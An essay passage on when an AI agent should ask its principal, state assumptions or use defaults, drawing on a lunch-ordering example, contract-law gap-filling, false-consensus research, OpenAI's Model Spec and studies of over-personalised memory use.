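Nobody would keep using an agent that asked about a possible quarrel with every café in town. Each question takes up some of the manager's time, so the agent should ask only when the answer is likely to save more than it costs. As a rule, it should ask when

$$p \times L > c$$

where p is the chance that this principal differs from what the agent would otherwise assume, L is the loss if the agent guesses wrong, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose one question costs the manager 1 unit of trouble, or about a minute. With invented figures, three points in the lunch order come out like this:

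| Assumption | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visitors would like a hot lunch | 30% | 10 | 3 | Ask |
| The visitors would like something to drink | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | Assume |
| No visitor has a severe nut allergy | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | Ask |

An agent that asked only when it was unsure would treat the drinks and the nuts alike, because it is 99% sure about both. Asking becomes worthwhile when the chance of a mistake exceeds c/L, which is 10% when the loss from a mistake is 10 but only 0.1% when the loss is 1,000.

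The rule assumes that the answer removes the risk. If the manager replies "no allergies" without checking with her visitors, most of the risk remains. The rule also assumes that each question can be judged separately. Twenty questions might each be worth slightly more than a minute of the manager's time, but if she receives all twenty, she will probably stop reading after the fifth.

But one answer can serve for many orders. If 5% of managers never want dessert and a wrong guess causes a loss of 10, the expected loss on a single order is 0.5, too little to justify asking. Over twelve monthly orders it is 6, if the preference lasts and the manager doesn't complain about the dessert. Linked data can show whether such preferences usually last.

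Population data help most with p. They can show roughly how many managers want a hot lunch, which is a reasonable starting point for a manager the agent knows nothing about. They also give rough estimates of how often people ignore questions and of typical losses, since allergic reactions are much the same everywhere. But they can't show how much a poor lunch would damage this manager's standing with this client, or that she will be in meetings until Thursday and would hate an interruption.

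The estimate of p is least useful when the loss is largest. With a loss of 1,000, the agent would need to know whether the chance of a mistake was 0.05% or 0.2%, and Whiting and Watts had only about 23 raters for each claim, too few to distinguish those rates. In such cases the agent should ask the principal without waiting for a better estimate.

### Why the principal often stays silent

The manager can tell the agent about anything unusual only if she realizes that it is unusual. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House showed why people often don't in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). They asked students at Stanford to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board with a slogan such as "Eat at Joe's". Students who agreed estimated that 62% of their fellow students would also agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

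This is less irrational than it looks, because a person's own choice is evidence about what others would choose, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989. If a student starts out thinking that every percentage is equally likely, her best estimate of the share who would agree becomes two thirds if she agrees herself and one third if she refuses. The students' estimates were very close to those figures. But Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that a real bias remains, because people gave their own answers more weight than other people's even when they could see both.

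A manager's silence is poor evidence that the usual assumption fits, whether the manager's reasoning is sound or biased. If 30% of managers prefer a cold lunch, those managers are the most likely to overestimate how many others share their preference, and so to see no need to tell the agent about it.

People also misjudge what others know. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this the curse of knowledge in 1989. In their experiment, one group of students forecast companies' earnings. A second group, who had seen the actual earnings, tried to predict those forecasts. Their predictions leaned towards the true figures, although they knew the first group had not seen them. Trading in an experimental market roughly halved the bias.

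In her 1990 doctoral research at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and predict how often a listener would recognize them. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads as they tapped, and they expected listeners to get half of the songs right. The listeners, who heard only the taps, recognized 3 out of 120.

A manager who writes "the usual place" has much the same problem. She has forgotten that the agent has never heard of her favorite deli. She may know that few people share her fondness for it, in which case she isn't making the mistake that Ross and colleagues described.

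### Questions the agent doesn't know to ask

Asking works only if the agent realizes there is something to ask about. An agent that doesn't know the head of the firm has fallen out with a café owner can't estimate p and would never think to ask about the quarrel.

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from programming tasks and let coding agents question a simulated user who knew the missing information. Talking to the user improved the agents' results by up to 74% over working alone, but the models were bad at telling which instructions were missing details.

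An agent that knows a fact is missing may still not identify which one. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems that lacked exactly one necessary fact and had them choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning. Newer models would probably do better, but the test was also easier than real life because the models chose from a list of possible questions.

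Aggregate data can help an agent write such a list itself, because they show what firms usually have rules about and what visitors often need. This may be the most useful way population data can help with idiosyncratic assumptions. But a sensible list wouldn't include a question about the café, because quarrels with caterers are too rare and too varied.

"Is there anything else I should know?" is easy to add, but it relies on the manager to notice what she has left out, which the curse of knowledge makes difficult. A draft order that names the café would probably do better, because the receptionist only has to see the name to remember the quarrel.

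### How courts fill gaps in contracts

Every contract leaves something out, and the parties sometimes dispute what is missing, so courts have long had to decide which party should have spoken. English judges have used a test for something much like a shared assumption. In *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939), Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an officious bystander who interrupts the negotiations to suggest an extra term. If both parties would "testily suppress him with a common 'Oh, of course!'", the term was already part of their contract.

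The manager and the caterer would both give that reply to a bystander who asked whether the agent was going to pay for the lunch, but they would not both give it to one who asked about the approved suppliers. In *Spring v National Amalgamated Stevedores and Dockers Society* (1956), a union argued that its contract with a docker included a duty to follow the Bridlington Agreement, a pact between unions about recruiting each other's members. The judge thought that if a bystander had mentioned the agreement, the docker would have answered, "What's that?" A term that only one party has heard of fails the test, however obvious it seems to that party.

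Courts also look at what people in a trade usually do. In *Hurst v. W. J. Lake & Co.* (1932), a contract for horse-meat scraps set a lower price for any that contained less than 50% protein. Some of the scraps tested at just over 49.5%. The seller said people in the business treated 49.5% as 50%, and the Supreme Court of Oregon allowed him to prove it. An outsider who read the contract would have got the price wrong, even though the wording looked precise.

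The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, calls such a practice a usage of trade. It separately recognizes a course of dealing, a pattern in two parties' earlier transactions that gives them a common understanding. One earlier order would not be a pattern, but if a caterer has included plates with each of the firm's last thirty orders, the firm can reasonably expect plates with the next.

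When these sources conflict, the Code puts what the parties wrote first, then how they have carried out the present contract, then their earlier dealings, and last the custom of the trade. An agent could use almost the same order. The manager's instruction should outweigh her past orders, which should outweigh what offices in general do.

In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), neither custom nor past dealings would have revealed to a carrier that a flour mill in Gloucester could not run until its broken crankshaft was replaced. The owners hired the carrier to take the shaft to Greenwich, where engineers needed it as a pattern for a new one. It arrived several days late, and the owners sued for the profits they lost during the delay. The Court of Exchequer held that a party who breaks a contract is liable only for losses that arise in the usual course of things, or that both sides would have had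 in mind when they made the contract. The lost profits were neither kind, so the owners had to bear them.

Baron Alderson, who gave the judgment, reasoned much as an agent with population data might. Most millers who send off a broken shaft, he thought, would not lose profits if it arrived late, because they might have a spare. These millers were unusual, and the carrier could not be expected to guess it. (According to the headnote of the published report, their servant had in fact told the carrier's clerk that the mill had stopped. The judges reasoned as if he hadn't.)

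### Defaults that make the informed party speak

A default is what a system assumes when nobody has said anything. A default that matches what most people want saves most people the trouble of speaking. The law and economics scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that courts should sometimes choose penalty defaults instead. At least one party would dislike such a default, which gives that party a reason to state what it wants and so inform the other side.

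They used *Hadley* as an example. Suppose a delay costs 90 millers £1 each and 10 millers £100 each. If carriers had to pay for every loss, they would expect to pay an average of £10.90 per delayed shaft and charge all the millers accordingly. They also wouldn't know which ten shafts to rush. If carriers owe only the ordinary £1 unless a miller warns them, the ten millers with a lot to lose have good reason to say so and pay for faster service.

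Under American law, if a contract for goods leaves out the price, a court can fill in a reasonable one, but if it leaves out the quantity, the court generally won't enforce the contract. Ayres and Gertner explained that the parties can easily write down how many tons they want, whereas a judge would have to guess, so the law requires the parties to state the quantity themselves.

Eric Posner, however, argued in 2006 that contract law contains no real penalty defaults, and the rule in *Hadley* also suits the 90 ordinary millers, who would not want to pay for insurance they don't need. But an agent's designer can use the distinction whether or not judges had it in mind.

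Including drinks in the lunch order is the ordinary kind of default, while refusing to spend anything until the manager sets a limit is the other kind. Setting a limit takes every manager a few seconds, including those who would have been happy with the agent's guess. The rule makes sense for spending because managers know their limit and can state it in two words, and limits vary widely between managers. The same rule would be irritating for napkins, because a manager with no preference would have to invent one.

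### Where the comparison with contracts breaks down

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this theory to AI by comparing a reward function, the formula that defines success for an AI system in training, to an incomplete contract. Suppose a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and there is a vase in the way. If the reward function doesn't mention vases, the robot has no reason to avoid the vase. A human worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the worker walks around it because law and custom fill in the missing term.

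Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that developers need to build AI systems that can learn and predict what a human community would read into an instruction, and that this is different from learning what individuals prefer. That seems right for shared assumptions, and models trained on human writing have acquired a good deal of this ability. That ability helps much less with a firm's own rules, which the wider community doesn't know.

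The comparison with contracts is weaker in other ways. Questions are much more useful to an agent than to a judge. The agent has to fill the gap before Thursday, but it can ask the manager while she still has no reason to distort her answer. A court fills a gap after something has gone wrong, when each side will claim to have assumed whatever now suits it.

An agent also lacks the financial incentive that *Hadley* gave millers and carriers. A miller who stayed silent risked his own money, and so did a carrier who ignored a warning, but an agent has no money to lose. If it orders from the wrong café, the manager and her firm bear the loss, whether or not she could have known to warn it. So either developers have to train the agent to ask, or courts have to make a person or company pay when it doesn't, as the tribunal did with Air Canada.

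Most importantly, a penalty works on people who knowingly withhold information. Ayres and Gertner were thinking partly of a miller who keeps quiet to get a cheaper rate. The manager has no such motive. She hasn't thought of the café, so no penalty can make her mention it, though a well-timed reminder might.

*Hadley* still suggests a sensible division of labour. The agent should raise issues that anyone familiar with offices could foresee, such as budgets and allergies, while the manager has to volunteer what only someone inside the firm would know, such as the quarrel with the café.

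### Asking, showing and stating

A direct question works best when the manager knows the answer and can state it briefly, as with "What is the most I can spend per head?" It works less well for "What kind of lunch would impress this client?", because she may be able to recognize a suitable menu but not describe one.

For assumptions of that kind, the agent can show her two or three menus and let her choose. Well-chosen menus let the agent learn her taste from fewer choices, as Shenfeld and colleagues found in tests mostly on simulated users. But she can choose only from the menus she sees, so the agent should also let her say what is wrong with all of them.

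Often the agent can proceed on its best guess and tell her what it has assumed: "I've assumed a limit of twelve dollars a head and will place the order at three o'clock unless you change it." This suits assumptions that are probably right and easy to correct. Suppose 5% of managers would object and a wrong guess costs 10. A silent guess then costs 0.5 on average, and a question costs 1. If the note takes 0.1 to read, the manager spots four wrong guesses in five, and each correction costs 1, the expected cost is

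$$0.1 + 0.05 \times (0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 10) = 0.24$$

which is better than either alternative. For the nut allergy, with a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000, the same calculation gives about 2.1, and asking is cheaper. The one note in five that she doesn't read properly matters too much.

The calculation also leaves out an advantage of stating assumptions, which is that the agent can mention a point without recognizing that it is doubtful. A short summary of the whole order, with the supplier, time, price and menu, may expose a mistake that neither the agent nor the manager would have thought to ask about.

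### OpenAI's instructions to its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, covers all these methods. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models that when they were unsure what a user wanted, they should give a robust answer or a safe guess, "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate". It told models acting as agents to be more cautious and to minimize irreversible harm from misunderstandings. By default, these agents were to assume that users want roughly what "an average, reasonable human being" would want, and to avoid trivial questions.

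The average person is a good guide to assumptions that most people share. Where people differ, assuming what the average person would serves only those who are typical, so it is important that the model recognize which kind of assumption it is making.

For longer tasks, OpenAI wanted the agent and the user to agree in advance on what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to check. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a plan that sets a $4,000 budget and assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, then asks for corrections. The user never mentioned a budget, so proposing one gives them a chance to reject the figure. OpenAI also warned against asking for too many confirmations, since users might get into the habit of approving everything.

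An agent can also reduce L instead of asking more questions. For example, when a user wants old promotional emails deleted, the assistant can offer to archive them, so that a mistake is easy to undo. The lunch agent could similarly choose a caterer that accepts cancellations until Wednesday.

OpenAI published a major revision of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, with a new section on context such as earlier conversations and stored memories. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the changes, a model should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when a matter is unclear or sensitive or an action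 would be costly. The article describes an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed.

KIberblick reports that the revision also tells models not to treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and to distinguish what the user told them from what they inferred. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. For example, if the firm has restricted the agent to approved suppliers, the agent may not order from an unapproved deli just because the manager has often done so.

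The revised Spec therefore keeps the advice on asking and adds detail about memory. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous Spec in philosophy and practice. Nobody could override the previous Spec's principle on controlling side effects, such as spending money and sending emails, but users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted this change, although it may make little practical difference.

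His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The example of the changed bank details seems to have the same problem, since almost anyone would want the agent to check. A bill 15% higher than usual would be a harder example, because some people would want the agent to ask about it and others would find the question annoying. A model can't tell from words like "costly" where to draw the line.

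OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In its own tests, overall compliance rates were 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover every kind of behaviour in the Spec, so a model could score well and still ask too rarely or too often.

### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

Memory could spare an agent most questions, such as asking again for a limit the manager has already given, but only if the agent can tell when a remembered preference applies. Recent models often use what they remember where it doesn't belong, which researchers call over-personalisation.

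*PersistBench* (2026) gives the example of a user who once nearly drowned while scuba diving and now fears deep water. When the user asked for documentaries about deep-sea exploration, models warned about the phobia instead of recommending any. The word "deep" apparently led them to apply a memory about health to a request about television.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) distinguishes three ways a correct memory can do harm. An agent can return to the same preference too often, reveal something private in the wrong setting, or personalise an answer that didn't need it. An agent that knew the manager had once enjoyed a taco truck might order tacos every month. It might explain the menu to all the visitors by mentioning that one of them has coeliac disease. Or it might bring up tacos when the manager asks what time the caterer opens.

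Part of the problem is that systems retrieve too much. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that they fetched memories unrelated to the request, and that models then gave the memories more attention than the request itself, after adjusting for length. Attention here means the weights a model uses internally to combine pieces of text. These weights are only rough evidence of what influenced an answer, but they are consistent with the behaviour.

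Models use preferences even when they can tell that those preferences don't apply, so better retrieval would not be enough. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) gave models a user's preferences and a request, asked which preferences applied, and then asked the same models to carry out the request. On one benchmark, Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the preferences that didn't apply, but a judge scored its answers 9.44 out of 10 for how strongly they reflected those same preferences.

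When the researchers next had models label each preference and then answer in one go, the labels got worse. Ministral-3-8B correctly rejected 84% of the unsuitable preferences when that was its only task, but just 19% when it also had to write an answer. Models mostly followed their own labels, so the mistakes usually came from the labeling rather than the writing. Models that reasoned at length before answering had the same problem.

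To find out what had changed, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned towards applying each preference. The score is

$$s = \log p(\text{apply}) - \log p(\text{suppress})$$

so the model applies a preference when s is above zero. They found that the prospect of writing an answer raised the scores in general but left the model nearly as good at telling suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. For example, suppose a suitable preference scores 2 and an unsuitable one scores −1. If both scores rise by 2, to 4 and 1, the order is still right but the model now applies both. Subtracting 2 from each score would restore the correct decisions. The researchers did much the same, using a single correction estimated from separate data, and it reduced the unwanted preferences while largely keeping the wanted ones.

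Only someone with access to a model's internal probabilities can make that correction. Having the model label the preferences before answering is easier, and it reduced the problem in every test. On the same benchmark, the score for unwanted preferences fell from 9.51 to 3.12 with Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 9.33 to 8.62 with Ministral-3-8B. The models judged preferences best when they didn't also have to write an answer, so a developer might do better to have one model pick out the relevant preferences and pass only those to another that writes the answer.

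All the models that Jang and colleagues tested were fairly small open ones, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. But the result suggests that agents may not need to ask fewer questions as they learn more about their principals. A remembered preference saves a question when it applies but can cause an error when it doesn't. An agent should therefore store the occasion along with the preference, since a note such as "twelve dollars a head for routine visits" is much safer than "likes cheap lunches".

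### What to put in standing instructions

The manager can also write down her assumptions once, in a document that the agent reads before every task. As coding teams have found with their instruction files, this works best for unusual practices that the agent couldn't find elsewhere. Stating a constraint can have a large effect, as it did in the *AM-Bench* tests.

Writing a rule down takes longer than answering one question, but the rule applies to many orders. If a rule takes five minutes to write and prevents a loss equivalent to ten minutes in one order out of twenty, it saves half a minute per order on average and makes up for the writing time after ten orders. The manager also has to keep the document up to date, since an agent that relies on an old supplier list may do worse than one that has to ask.

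Knowing what to include is the hard part, because the curse of knowledge affects standing instructions as much as single ones. The manager could recall what the last temporary assistant got wrong instead of trying to list what she takes for granted. A capable newcomer's mistakes are a good guide to what outsiders don't know, and she can add to the document whenever the agent makes a new one. But she shouldn't wait for the agent to make a mistake that could put someone in hospital.

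The best source for an assumption depends on who holds it, whether anyone has written it down, and whether the person who holds it can put it into words:

| Type of assumption | Example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact about the world | Hot food goes cold | Training data, without asking |
| Basic rule that protects other people | The caterer must be paid | Training data, and the principal can't waive it |
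| Common courtesy | Visitors get something to drink | Training data, unless the principal says otherwise |
| Custom that varies between cultures | A proper lunch is hot | Data from the right population, with the assumption stated, or a question if a mistake would offend |
| Custom of a trade | How much notice caterers need | Data from that trade, checked with the supplier |
| Need of a particular guest | A nut allergy | A question to the guest, usually through the manager |
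| Written rule of the firm | The list of approved suppliers | The firm's current documents or standing instructions |
| Unwritten rule of the firm | Never order from a certain café | A statement from someone at the firm, perhaps prompted by a draft order |
| Personal limit that is easy to state | Twelve dollars a head for routine visits | One question, then memory that records the occasion |
| Taste that is hard to put into words | A menu that would suit this client | A choice between options, with room to reject them all |
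| Temporary local fact | The lift is out of order on Thursday | The principal or the building's notices |
| Point on which the principal has no view | Cloth or paper napkins | Any reasonable default, without asking |
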